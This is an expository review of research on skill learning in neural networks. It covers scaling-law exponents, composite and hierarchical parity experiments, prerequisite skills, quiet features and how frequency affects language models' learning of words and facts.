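| Pythia | 0.083 | 0.037 to 0.06 | 0.077 | 0.083 |

The original fit is somewhat closer to the prediction from separate learning times, but the refitted exponents are clearly closer to the Domino model's. Besiroglu and colleagues give each refitted exponent a standard error of 0.02, so the data exponent is more than four standard errors above the prediction from separate learning times and within one standard error of the Domino model's. But the step exponents that Michaud and colleagues measured on Pythia's training curves are below both predictions, and further below the Domino model's.

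The parameter exponents for Chinchilla and Pythia probably differ so much in large part because only one of the fits included a loss floor. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a floor of about 1.7, while Michaud and colleagues fitted the mean loss directly. The test is useful only if the exponents are large, and their size depends heavily on whether the fit includes a floor.

The formula matters as well. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested the Chinchilla law's separate terms for parameters and data on a published set of 404 training runs, with models of 100 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and found that parameters and data interact throughout that range. They propose

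L(N, D) = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

where k = 1 gives the Chinchilla law. On a second set of runs, their law reduced the average error in predicting the loss of the largest models from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent. With unlimited data the parameter exponent is k·a, and with unlimited parameters the data exponent is k·b. Videau and colleagues stress that fitted values don't carry over from one formula to the other, so the 0.35 and 0.37 of the refitted Chinchilla law may partly reflect a formula that is wrong at the extremes.

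SoftQ, the law that Xu and colleagues derived from the quantization hypotheses, is a special case of this formula in which a/b = 1 + α. The Domino model would require a and b to be equal. Comparing the two on the same runs would be a fairer test than comparing exponents from the Chinchilla law. A fit can't contribute to this test if its procedure forces the exponents to be equal, as in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which reports 0.353 for both.

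Results also depend on how models are trained and how their parameters are counted. Two well-known scaling studies disagreed about how to divide computation between parameters and data. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), later work traced the disagreement to factors including the learning-rate warm-up period, how the optimiser was tuned and whether the parameters that represent the vocabulary were counted.

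Even a precise match between exponents can be misleading. With 1,000 skills and frequencies proportional to 1/k, the Geometry model produced a parameter exponent of about 0.34, the same as Chinchilla's. Liu and colleagues contrast this with the exponent of 0 predicted by the quantization hypotheses for α = 0. But that prediction assumes infinitely many skills. With only 1,000, the unlearned skills' share of total frequency falls with an apparent exponent of about 0.30 as the number of learned skills rises from 10 to 100, even without interference. Most of the match could therefore come from the finite number of skills.

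The finite list matters just as much in the parity experiments, where the true frequencies are known. Liu and colleagues tried four Adam settings on the 500 parity tasks, including one that amounts to SignGD. With the settings that performed best, the step exponents tended to lie between the two theories' predictions, α/(α+1) and α. For α = 0.4, allowing for the finite list raises these predictions from 0.29 and 0.40 to about 0.44 and 0.62 between the tenth and the hundredth task. The 0.45 that Michaud and colleagues measured then agrees with the 0.44 predicted by separate learning times.

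The learning times of the individual tasks suggest a different answer. If the time to learn skill k is proportional to k, as in the Domino model, then for α = 0.4 it is proportional to p_k^−0.71. The measured exponent is −0.81, about two thirds of the way from plain gradient descent's −1 to the Domino model's −0.71. But Adam can also speed up rare skills without competition, as it does when each skill has its own weights, so the measured exponent doesn't show whether the skills compete.

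## Skills that depend on earlier skills

Many real skills seem to depend on earlier ones. Adding long numbers involves carrying digits, and answering questions in Spanish involves knowing some Spanish. Unrelated skills, by contrast, may compete for updates, but a network could still learn any one of them alone.

The order in which a network learns skills can't show whether it had to learn one before another, because a prerequisite is always at least as frequent as the skills that need it.

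### The removal test

A better experiment removes the examples that teach only the supposed prerequisite, then measures whether the network still learns the later skill and how long it takes. If the learning time doesn't change, the later skill doesn't depend on the earlier one. If the network takes longer, the earlier skill helps but isn't required. The claim that skills have no prerequisites fails only if the network never learns the later skill, which in practice means not before the experiment ends.

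The test is fair only if the number of examples of the later skill in each batch stays the same and the remaining examples don't teach the prerequisite. A network trained on a corpus with no single-digit sums could still learn to add digits from the long sums, since getting one digit of an answer right lowers the loss. Parity tasks avoid this problem because a partly correct solution does no better than guessing.

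### Composite parity tasks

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark ran this test in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025), using a new version of multitask sparse parity. Each task still has its own relevant positions, but no two tasks share a position, and several control bits can be on at once. The answer is the parity of all the relevant bits for the tasks whose control bits are on. Suppose task A uses positions 1, 4 and 6, task B uses positions 2, 5 and 7, and the task bits are 10110010. The answer to A is 0 and the answer to B is 1. With both control bits on, the answer is the parity of all six bits, which is 1. A network can compute this directly from the six bits, or compute the answers to A and B and combine them.

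In the main experiment, each of four component tasks depended on four of 64 bits, and a composite task switched on all four components, so its answer depended on 16 bits. The networks had two hidden layers of 128 neurons and trained with Adam. All five tasks were equally frequent, with 2,000 examples of each per batch, but the networks learned the components before the composite. This could be because a parity of four bits is easier to learn than one of 16, so the researchers also trained networks on the composite task alone, again with 2,000 examples per batch.

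| Training data | Networks that learned the composite task within 2 billion examples | Composite examples among the 2 billion | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components and composite | 27 of 40 | 400 million | 200,000 |
| Composite only | 0 of 40 | 2 billion | 1 million |

Most of the 27 successful networks needed at most 200 million examples, 40 million of them from the composite task. The networks trained without the component tasks saw far more composite examples over far more steps, but none of them learned the composite task. Competition between tasks can't explain this failure, because removing four competing tasks should have made learning faster.

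The result also shows that a skill's use frequency does not always predict whether a network learns it. If a network solves the composite task through its components, it needs each component for 40 per cent of the examples in the mixed data (the component's own fifth and the composite fifth) and for every example in the composite-only data. Removing the component tasks therefore raised each component's use frequency, but the networks no longer succeeded. A high use frequency helps only if the examples that need a skill also move the weights towards it.

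Composite examples give almost no such push. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four positions out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) prove in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that training time can grow exponentially with the number of relevant bits. Their proof covers networks with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent with random noise added to each step. Lack of capacity does not explain the failure, because a network with one more neuron than there are relevant bits could represent the parity exactly. The slopes depend on how strongly a neuron's activity correlates with a parity of the relevant bits. For k bits and randomly drawn weights, the average squared correlation is below 6·e^(−k/4). As k grows, the slopes soon become so small that the noise outweighs them and the weights drift randomly.

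The theorem's constants are so loose that, for a run of a million steps, it guarantees nothing about parities of fewer than about 250 bits. It also doesn't cover Adam. So it supports the explanation in general but doesn't prove that 16 bits should be too many.

When the component tasks are in the data, a network doesn't have to learn a 16-bit parity from scratch. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the four component parities and the second computes the parity of those four results. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) presents earlier theory based on a similar idea. It studies functions whose complicated terms can be reached from simpler ones by adding inputs step by step. With bits written as +1 and −1, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is such a function because each term extends the one before it, whereas x₁x₂x₃ alone has no simpler term to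 start from. Abbe and colleagues prove that certain networks can learn such functions in a number of steps that grows only polynomially, by combining simpler features layer by layer.

If networks combine finished components in a later layer, depth should help. Of 40 networks with one hidden layer, 19 learned the composite task from the mixed data, compared with 27 of those with two. The networks with one hidden layer also took much longer. A further comparison suggested that the difference in parameter count was not the main reason. But more depth is not always better. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that, in small networks trained to reproduce images, reusable internal structure peaked at a depth that varied from image to image.

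The layered explanation does not easily account for the 19 successes, because a network with one hidden layer has no second one in which to combine the components. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that broad data must also help in some other way. Perhaps the network only learns from the component tasks which 16 of the 64 bits matter. That would make the composite task much easier to learn. The removal test shows that networks needed the component examples to learn the composite task in the time available, but it does not show whether they reuse the component computations.

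Liu and colleagues tested whether one skill depends on others by training a network to give three answers for every string of 32 bits: the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The four-bit answer began to improve just after the network had mastered the two smaller tasks. Because this could have been a Domino effect between unrelated skills, they replaced the four-bit task with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but unrelated to the other two. The network then learned it much later. Competition was similar in both cases, so the delay is good evidence that the smaller tasks had helped. The network did eventually make progress on the unrelated task, so the earlier skills only save time on a four-bit parity, but a network may not learn a 16-bit parity at all without them.

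Michaud and colleagues describe their task as "fairly contrived" and say it's unclear whether real tasks show effects this strong. In many domains, training on narrow data works well. They point out that self-driving cars, for example, don't need to learn from a broad corpus of text.

### Demand and conditional complexity

A theory of learning order therefore has to allow for skills that become easier once the network has learned others. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, a paper from September 2026, proposes a theory in which demand and conditional complexity determine the order. Demand is the share of examples that need a skill, including those that need it only as part of another skill. Conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given the skills the network already has.

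Suppose that learning skill q requires moving the weights a distance d_q in some direction. An average example that needs the skill pushes them in that direction with strength s_q, and a share p_q of all examples need it. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η then moves the weights by about η·p_q·s_q, so the learning time is

T_q ≈ d_q / (η·p_q·s_q) = κ_q / (η·p_q), where κ_q = d_q / s_q

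Here κ_q is the conditional complexity. The network next learns the skill with the highest priority, p_q/κ_q. If κ_q were the same for every skill, learning time would be proportional to 1/p_q, as in the original derivation of the step exponent. But both d_q and s_q can change whenever the network learns something. In the paper's example, computing x^8 is much easier for a network that can already square a number, because it only has to square three times.

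Dependence on earlier skills can change the order in which a network learns. In an invented example, digit recognition has a demand of 0.1 and a complexity of 1. Addition has a demand of 0.02, and its complexity falls from 200 to 2 once the network recognises digits. Naming capital cities has a demand of 0.005 and a complexity that stays at 1.

| Skill | Priority at the start | Priority after digit recognition |
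|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | 0.1 | – |
| Addition | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Capital cities | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The network learns digits, then addition, then capitals. If it could not learn digits, it would learn capitals first and take 100 times as long to learn addition.

In the extreme case, one skill is a strict prerequisite for another, and the network cannot learn the second until it has the first. These prerequisites form a partial order, meaning that some pairs of skills must be learned in a fixed order while others can be learned in either order. At any moment the network can learn only the skills whose prerequisites it already has, which the paper calls the frontier, and it learns the one with the highest priority next. Under QH2, the number of skills learned fully described the network's state, but with prerequisites the description must include which skills it has learned.

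The composite parity results fit this account. In the composite-only data, the components have the highest possible demand, but the gradient towards them from each example is so weak that their conditional complexity is enormous. However, the account explains this only after the fact, because any learning time is consistent with some value of κ_q. Testing it requires tasks whose complexity is known or at least equal. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent and ignores gradients from examples that don't need the skill, which leaves out most of the interference between skills.

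Liu and colleagues include both competition and dependence by adding a factor B_k to the Resource model:

du_k/dt = −η·B_k·p_k·u_k / (Σ p_j·u_j + N_0)

If skill k needs both skill i and skill j, B_k is (s_i·s_j)^γ, where s_i and s_j are the levels of the two earlier skills. If either one is enough, B_k is the larger of s_i^γ and s_j^γ. With γ = 1 and both earlier skills half learned, a skill that needs both progresses at a quarter of its normal speed. Liu and colleagues give γ as 0.01, which may be a misprint. At that value, B_k exceeds 0.9 once both earlier skills are 1 per cent learned, so it would hardly delay learning. The denominator doesn't contain B_k, so a blocked skill still takes its share of the updates and slows down all the others.

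Liu and colleagues used this model to simulate skills with various dependency graphs. In one simulation, skill 3 depended on skill 2, which depended on skill 1, and skill 1 had the fewest examples devoted to it while skill 3 had the most. The model still learned them in the order 1, 2, 3. This order contradicts frequency if we count only the examples devoted to each skill, but not if we count every example that needs the skill, because the examples of skills 2 and 3 also need skill 1. In another simulation, where having either of two earlier skills was enough, the skill at the end of all the chains was not the last one the model mastered. Liu and colleagues consider inferring the dependency graph from the learning curves an extremely hard problem, and they have not solved it.

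### Hierarchical sparse parity

To test the theory of demand and complexity, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* introduces parity tasks arranged in trees. The task at the root of a tree is the parity of two bits. Every other task is the NAND of its parent's answer and its own two-bit parity. NAND gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. Moving a parity to another level of the tree generally changes the answer, so a chain of tasks can't collapse into one large parity. The target for each training example is the answer to one task. The network's input includes the bits and a label for the task, but not the tree or the parent's answer.

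The researchers first trained a network on 64 two-bit parities that did not build on one another, with the frequency of the kth task proportional to 1/k. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean the network learned the tasks exactly in order of frequency. Four further runs with new starting weights or a new assignment of frequencies gave correlations between −0.63 and −0.77. All the tasks had two relevant bits, so frequency influenced the order but did not fully determine it. The researchers attribute the remaining variation in the order partly to bits that several tasks shared.

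In a second experiment, each of 32 tasks was the NAND of a private bit and a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other tasks. Learning just one of the two inputs lowers the loss on a NAND task, unlike on a composite parity. A network that has learned neither input can do no better than predict 1 with probability 3/4, for a loss of 0.81 bits. If it has learned one input, the answer is determined when that input is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when it is 1, so the average loss is 0.5 bits. With both inputs the loss is zero. The loss on a task should therefore fall in two steps. On the task described in detail, the network had largely learned the private bit by step 750 and the shared parity only by about step 12,500. In between, the loss stayed close to 0.5 bits.

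The loss is also clearly not additive here. Either ingredient saves 0.31 bits if the network learns it first and 0.5 bits if it comes second, so the value of a skill depends on which others the network already has. Neither ingredient is a prerequisite for the other. The staircase comes from a single run, and the researchers caution that it doesn't prove the network computes the two inputs separately.

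The most informative experiment varied how often parent skills, and the child skills that depend on them, appeared in the data. The skill trees had only two levels, and three runs gave 96 parent-child pairs.

| Child examples for each parent example | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

When the parent and child tasks were about equally frequent, the network always learned the parent first. When the child was five times as frequent, the network usually learned the child first, even though the child's definition contains the parent. The parent is therefore not a strict prerequisite. A child at the second level depends on only four bits, so a network can learn it directly from enough examples. The same tasks can look like a hierarchy or a list of separate skills, depending on how often each appears in the data.

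In a larger hierarchy of 60 tasks, depth had a small effect on learning time. Learning time was proportional to p^−0.98, where p is the share of examples devoted to the task, and each additional level multiplied learning time by about 1.14. At the same frequency, a task three levels further down would take about 1.5 times as long to learn. The researchers interpret this to mean that depth slows learning somewhat, but they don't take it as evidence that the network reuses its answers to the parent tasks.

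The contrast with composite parity probably depends on whether the network can learn the task directly. A network that can't learn a 16-bit parity directly has to learn the components first, whereas one that can learn a four-bit function directly may learn it with or without the components. Whether one skill is a prerequisite for another therefore depends on the network, the training data and the training time, as well as on the tasks.

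### How a power law can survive dependence

If skills build on one another, the frequency of a skill depends on the skills that build on it, because every example that needs a later skill also needs the earlier ones. The loss can still follow a power law. Suppose the skills form a tree, and each example needs the skills along one path that starts at the root and stops at some depth. Every example needs the root skill. Each skill has two children, and each child is needed by a quarter as many examples as its parent.

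| Network has learned all skills to depth | Number of skills learned | Demand for each skill at that depth | Share of examples that still lack a skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 7 | 1/16 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 15 | 1/64 | 1/16 |

After the network has learned n skills, the unsolved share is 1/(n+1), which is very nearly a power law with α = 1, even though every skill except the root has a prerequisite.

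The general derivation uses two functions of depth. W(d) is the number of skills down to depth d, and p(d) is the typical demand at that depth. A skill at depth d then has a rank k of about W(d). The assumption that carries the argument is

log p(d) ≈ −(α+1)·log W(d) + constant

Replacing W(d) by k gives p_k ∝ k^−(α+1), which is QH3. Summing the demand for unlearned skills then gives a loss proportional to n^−α, as before. If each skill has ρ children and demand falls by a factor of β at each level, then α+1 is log β / log ρ. For ρ = 2 and β = 4, α+1 is 2, as in the table.

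Skill frequencies follow a power law if the number of skills grows exponentially with depth and demand for them falls exponentially, so the power law doesn't have to be a separate fact. Polynomial growth with polynomial decline also produces a power law, but a mixture doesn't. For example, if the number of skills grows polynomially and demand falls exponentially, the loss falls faster than any power law. The assumption that growth and decline take the same form is therefore strong, and it is close to the power law it is meant to explain, because it amounts to assuming that demand is a power of rank. Nobody has measured W(d) or p(d) for natural text.

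The derivation also requires the network to learn skills roughly in order of demand. Prerequisites don't prevent this, since they always have at least as much demand as the skills that build on them, but large differences in conditional complexity could. Each missing skill must add a similar amount to the loss, and the number of parameters and examples needed to learn a skill must not change with its rank. If the number of parameters needed for skill k grows as k^δ, the parameter exponent becomes α/(1+δ). If the number of examples needed grows as k^ε, the data exponent becomes α/(1+α+ε). A network that reuses earlier skills might need fewer parameters for later ones, which would make δ negative and the loss curve steeper.

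The researchers tested the case with constant costs on hierarchical parity, where they could choose how fast demand fell with depth. To measure the effect of parameter count, they trained networks of ten widths on 504 tasks. To measure the effect of data, they trained one wide network for each value of α on 4,088 tasks, using fresh examples throughout.

| α set by the design | α_N measured | α_D predicted | α_D measured | α_D, earlier half | α_D, later half |
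|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.203 | 0.167 | 0.183 | 0.188 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.200 | 0.253 | 0.284 | 0.153 |
| 0.34 | 0.320 | 0.253 | 0.288 | 0.434 | 0.116 |

The parameter exponents match α very closely. The data exponents are less convincing because the curves flatten considerably between the earlier and later halves of the range, so the fitted value depends on which part of the range is used.

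The networks also may not have relied much on the hierarchy. Producing the intended demands in a tree of limited depth requires requesting the bottom tasks much more often than their parents, by a ratio of about 3.4 for α = 0.20 and 1.9 for α = 0.34. In the two-level experiment, networks learned some children before their parents when this ratio was 2, and did so in most cases when it was 5. The networks in the scaling runs may therefore have learned many of the bottom tasks directly. The paper acknowledges that scaling curves alone cannot establish that a network follows the partial order.

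### Features that form before the loss falls

All these experiments use the network's answers to determine when it learned a skill. But a network may learn part of a skill earlier, without any visible effect on its answers. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* looks for such parts inside transformers trained on ten problems with known algorithms, including binary addition, multiplication and finding routes through graphs. The algorithms specify intermediate results, such as the carry in addition. The researchers looked for these results using linear probes, which are simple models trained to read a given quantity from the network's internal activity.

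On several tasks, probes could decode some of these results while the network's loss was still nearly flat. The paper calls these early results quiet features. They included the carry in addition and multiplication, and the queue in breadth-first search, which lists the points the algorithm has found but not yet explored.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. To check for this, the researchers erased the probe's direction from the network's activity and compared the damage with that from erasing a random direction.

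| Task | Erased feature | Loss before | Loss after erasing the feature | Loss after erasing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | carry | below 10^−9 | 0.031 | below 10^−9 |
| Addition, 64 bits | carry | below 10^−9 | 0.046 | about 2 × 10^−8 |
| Breadth-first search | queue | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |
| Largest sum of consecutive numbers | whether the previous number is negative | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

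Erasing the carry damaged addition badly, so the trained network uses it. Erasing another feature, the next bit of the first number, made no difference in 16-bit addition but did in longer sums. The paper suggests that the loss stays flat because these tasks are close to all-or-nothing, so getting a few parts right rarely produces a correct answer.

These results make it plausible that networks assemble a skill from parts they learned earlier. They also show that a sudden drop in loss may occur when a network learns the last part of a skill, rather than the whole skill at once. But the evidence for prerequisites is weaker than in the composite parity experiment. Erasing a feature from a trained network shows that the network uses the feature, but not that it had to learn the feature first. Some features that depend on one another in the algorithm appeared at about the same time. Many quiet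 features also became harder to read again in networks trained with more computation, perhaps because those networks found another way to represent the solution.

### Using dependencies to choose training data

If some skills make others easier to learn, a good training set should contain both. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) were early to turn this idea into a method in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. They define a skill by a set of training data. They draw an arrow from skill i to skill j if a model trained on an equal mixture of both needs no more data in total to learn j than a model trained on j alone. Half of the mixture is examples of i, so these must help the model learn j at least as much as the examples of j they replace.

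This criterion is both stricter and looser than the removal test. An earlier skill that helps only a little won't pass, but one that passes need not be necessary. Similar data also produces arrows in both directions. If one splits a dataset at random into groups, each group helps with all the others, although no group is a prerequisite for another. The density of arrows therefore depends heavily on how researchers divide the data:

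| Dataset | Division into skills | Share of possible arrows present |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions and responses) | type of instruction | 97.4% |
| Natural Instructions (many language tasks) | category of task | 42.7% |
| Pile of Law (legal texts) | source | 3.9% |

Chen and colleagues expect their method to be useful mainly when learning a skill helps with some other skills but not all of them. If every skill helps with every other, random sampling is already good enough, and if no skill helps with any other, one should train only on the skill one wants.

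Researchers tested individual dependencies by training language models on different mixtures of skills. In one task, LEGO, a model is given a chain of variables, each equal to the previous one or to its opposite, and must find the value of one of them. A model trained equally on the first three variables learned the third in 36 per cent fewer steps than a model trained on the third alone. Only a third of its examples concerned the third variable, so it needed about a fifth as many examples of that kind.

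Such an arrow does not prove that one skill is a prerequisite for another. In a test on three-digit addition, a model learned the ones digit in 32 per cent fewer steps when it also trained on the tens digit, even though the tens digits are not needed to work out the ones. The two tasks may share useful features.

Dependencies also appeared in ordinary language tasks. A model learned to write questions in Spanish better when its training data also included English question writing and question answering in both languages. Its validation loss was 4.1 per cent lower than when it trained on Spanish question writing alone, although it saw only a quarter as many examples of that task. These models had already trained on general text, so the experiments show what speeds up further learning but don't show which skills a network needs when it starts from nothing.

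The Skill-it algorithm adjusts the mixture during training, giving more weight to skills the model hasn't learned yet and to skills that help it learn those. On LEGO it raised accuracy by about 36 percentage points compared with random sampling. In a larger test, Chen and colleagues continued training a model of 3 billion parameters on RedPajama, a collection of web text, books, code and other sources. The model did better on standard tests after 1 billion tokens chosen by Skill-it than after 3 billion sampled evenly from the sources. However, better proportions could have helped even if none of the sources was a prerequisite for another.

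Later work has supplied the dependencies to the network more directly. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* tests this on writing numbers as English words, with only 300 training examples. The researchers wrote a short program for the task, divided it into 20 skills with 25 links between them, and trained a model with that structure. They then trained an ordinary transformer both to give the right answers and to match this model's internal results layer by layer. Its accuracy rose from 84.9 to 94.7 per cent, and from 61.7 to 89.0 per cent on numbers with zeros in the middle, such as 3002. The gain can't be credited to the dependencies alone, because the extra targets also gave the transformer much more guidance for each example.

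## Evidence on learning order in language models

In the parity experiments, researchers knew every skill and chose how often each one appeared. To test the same ideas on a language model, they have to name a skill in advance, estimate how often the training text requires it, and measure when the model learns it. Most of this work uses words and facts because a program can count them, but these are narrow skills. Knowing that Dante was born in Florence improves far fewer predictions than knowing how to form a plural, so results for facts may not carry over to broader skills.

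### Counting words and facts

Early work borrowed its methods from research on children. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four language models, including versions of GPT-2 and BERT, on 852 million tokens of books and Wikipedia articles. They tracked 611 words from a checklist used to measure children's vocabularies. At about 200 points in training, they measured each word's surprisal, which is the model's loss on the word in bits (−log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gives the word), averaged over up to 512 occurrences. They counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the random-guessing level to the model's lowest for that word.

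All four models learned frequent words earlier. The logarithm of a word's frequency accounted for 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in learning times (also on a logarithmic scale), compared with about 1 per cent for children.

The fit is very close, but part of it probably comes from how learning is measured. Chang and Bergen found that early in training, the models predict each word about as often as it occurs, whatever the context. Suppose a vocabulary has 32,768 tokens, so that random guessing gives a surprisal of 15 bits. A model that knows only word frequencies has a surprisal of 7 bits on a word that makes up one token in 128. If the word's final surprisal is 3 bits, the threshold for learning it is 9 bits, halfway between 15 and 3, so the word counts as learned before the model can use any context. A word that makes up one token in 131,072 would have a surprisal of 17 bits, which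 is worse than random guessing, so the model has to learn something about that word's contexts to reach the threshold.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) studied facts rather than words. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mention both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, rose from 25 per cent on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55 per cent on those with about 10,000. They tested finished models, so their results show which facts a model knows, not the order in which it learned them. Under QH2, the facts a model knows should be the ones that come first in the learning order, because a network always has the first n skills of the same sequence.

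The counts of documents mentioning both a question's subject and its answer were only a rough measure of relevance. When the researchers checked one document for each of 300 questions, 33 per cent of the documents contained the answer, 27 per cent contained something relevant and the rest contained nothing useful. Counts of documents mentioning only one of the two were worse, and no longer predicted accuracy when the subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

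Finding out when a model learns a fact requires testing it repeatedly during training. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with 1 billion parameters every 20,000 steps, using counts of how often the text mentions each person or thing, which are more accurate than counts of strings. The model recalled frequent facts better, but it learned and forgot facts throughout training. A fact that a model forgets and relearns has no single learning time. For related reasons, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), a study of models trained on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, measures how recall improves with the number of times a model has encountered a fact, instead of using a binary definition of learning.

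Other corpus statistics may predict the timing of learning more accurately than frequency does. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses counts of single words, pairs and triples to estimate how strongly the corpus favours the right answer to a factual prompt. On facts not used to fit the method, these estimates explained about 78 per cent of the variation in how three small Pythia models' preference for the right answer developed during training. The estimates reflect more than a fact's frequency, because even a common fact may begin with words that are usually followed by something else.

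### How difficulty can imitate frequency

All these studies are correlational, and in natural text rare skills may also be harder. For example, if learning a skill took 1,000 steps for each unit of difficulty and frequency had no effect, rare skills would still be learned later if they were harder.

| Skill | Uses per 1,000 tokens | Difficulty | Learning time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 1 | 1,000 |
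| B | 16 | 3 | 3,000 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 2,000 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4,000 |
| E | 2 | 6 | 6,000 |
| F | 1 | 5 | 5,000 |

The rank correlation between frequency and learning time is −0.89, stronger than the −0.80 in the experiment with 64 equally complex parity tasks, where frequency did affect the order. But even if added text made skill F as common as skill A, the model would still take 5,000 steps to learn F.

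Difficulty can also make the effect of frequency look larger than it is. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, learning time is proportional to difficulty divided by frequency, p. If difficulty happened to be proportional to p^(−0.5), learning time would be proportional to p^(−1.5) instead of p^(−1), and a researcher who ignored difficulty would attribute the whole difference in learning time to frequency.

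Leaving out other factors can also hide the effect of frequency, as data on children's vocabularies in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (2025) show. Frequency alone explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in when children learn words. With word length, concreteness, sentence length and word class included, frequent words clearly come earlier, and adding frequency raises the explained share from 36 to 42 per cent. Words such as "of" and "the" probably hide the effect in the simpler analysis, because they are very common but children learn to say them late.

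Kandpal and colleagues tried to rule out difficulty as the explanation by testing people on the same kinds of questions. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the pattern in the models. But they had the necessary text in front of them, so their results show only that the answers to the rare questions were easy to look up, and the facts may still have been hard to learn.

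Kandpal and colleagues obtained stronger evidence from a retraining experiment. They trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions, which removed about 30 per cent of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so those documents were a cause of the model's knowledge. But the experiment compares many documents with none, and it gives little evidence about rare facts because both models did badly on them. A better test of whether rare facts are also harder to learn would be to add more documents about them to the corpus.

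Prerequisites would also produce the same correlation between frequency and learning order. Distinguishing their effect from that of frequency requires something like the removal test, which is hard to apply to a web corpus because the basic skill appears almost everywhere in it.

### Artificial facts at chosen frequencies

Made-up facts avoid most of these problems, because researchers can choose how often each appears and make all of them equally hard to learn. They usually use short biographies of invented people, with randomly chosen birthplaces, universities, employers and so on. No fact follows from any other, and the facts can't have appeared elsewhere in the model's training data.

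In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested this by training a model of about 42 million parameters on 1 billion tokens, mostly web text, that included biographies of 20,000 invented people. They divided the people into nine groups, whose biographies appeared 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 256 times. They assigned people to groups in rotation and drew names and facts independently, so the common facts were no easier than the rare ones. The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 per cent between roughly 10 and 100 exposures.

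Since only frequency differed between the groups, this is strong evidence that frequency affects which facts a model learns. It also partly supports the assumption that a skill needs a minimum number of examples, τ, but the threshold is soft. Even for facts of the same kind, reaching 80 per cent recall took about ten times as many exposures as reaching 20 per cent.

Lu and Zhang mainly studied training with less precise arithmetic, which takes less compute. With a simulated 4-bit number format, the model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, though its loss on web text was only 2 per cent higher. So the number of examples a fact needs depends on how the model is trained, but the difference has little effect on average loss. In their experiments with only biographies, the most frequent of the nine groups supplied half of the fact tokens, so rare facts had little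 weight in the average.

*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reverses the procedure. While a 1-billion-parameter model trained, an algorithm compared the model's knowledge of some facts with a target. At first, the algorithm doubled the number of inserted texts whenever knowledge was below the target and halved it whenever it was above. This method can estimate how many encounters a model needs to reach the target, but the researchers caution that the number of texts varied throughout training and that texts written by another model may be less informative than natural ones.

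Adding facts to a model that has already been trained gives a similar but weaker pattern. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B further on documents that presented 40 false facts as true. The model accepted these facts 8 per cent of the time with one document per fact, 28 per cent with 100, and only 32 per cent with 500.

### Facts that wait for a shared mechanism

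In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) examined when models learn facts during training. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters only on invented biographies and tested it on new sentences about each person, so it had to know the facts and not just the wording.

The loss fell in three stages. The model first learned which answers were possible. If there are 100 equally likely university subjects, for example, a model that has learned only this has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6, when predicting a person's subject. The loss then stayed at this level for a long time before the model began to learn facts about individual people. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people. Everyone appeared equally often, so doubling the population halved each person's frequency. The result is therefore consistent with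 a waiting time proportional to 1/p_k.

The cause of the plateau is harder to reconcile with the idea that skills are independent. To recall a fact about a person, a transformer has to use its attention layers, which let a token draw on information from earlier tokens, to connect the person's name to the place where the answer belongs. Zucchet and colleagues found that the attention patterns that do this formed during the plateau. When they trained a new model from the start with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

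All the facts share this machinery, so the time to learn one person's facts can depend on how often other people appear. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making some people appear more often than others. The plateau was shortest when the frequency of the k-th most common person was proportional to k^(−a), with a between 0.6 and 0.8. The most common people largely determined how long the plateau lasted, and the rarest determined how quickly the model learned the whole population afterwards.

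In another experiment, the model trained first on biographies of only some of the people, then on everyone's equally. It finished with more knowledge than a model that had trained on everyone throughout, especially when the population was large. It saw fewer biographies overall of the people left out at first, so frequency alone can't explain the gain. Learning the first group must have made later learning more efficient.

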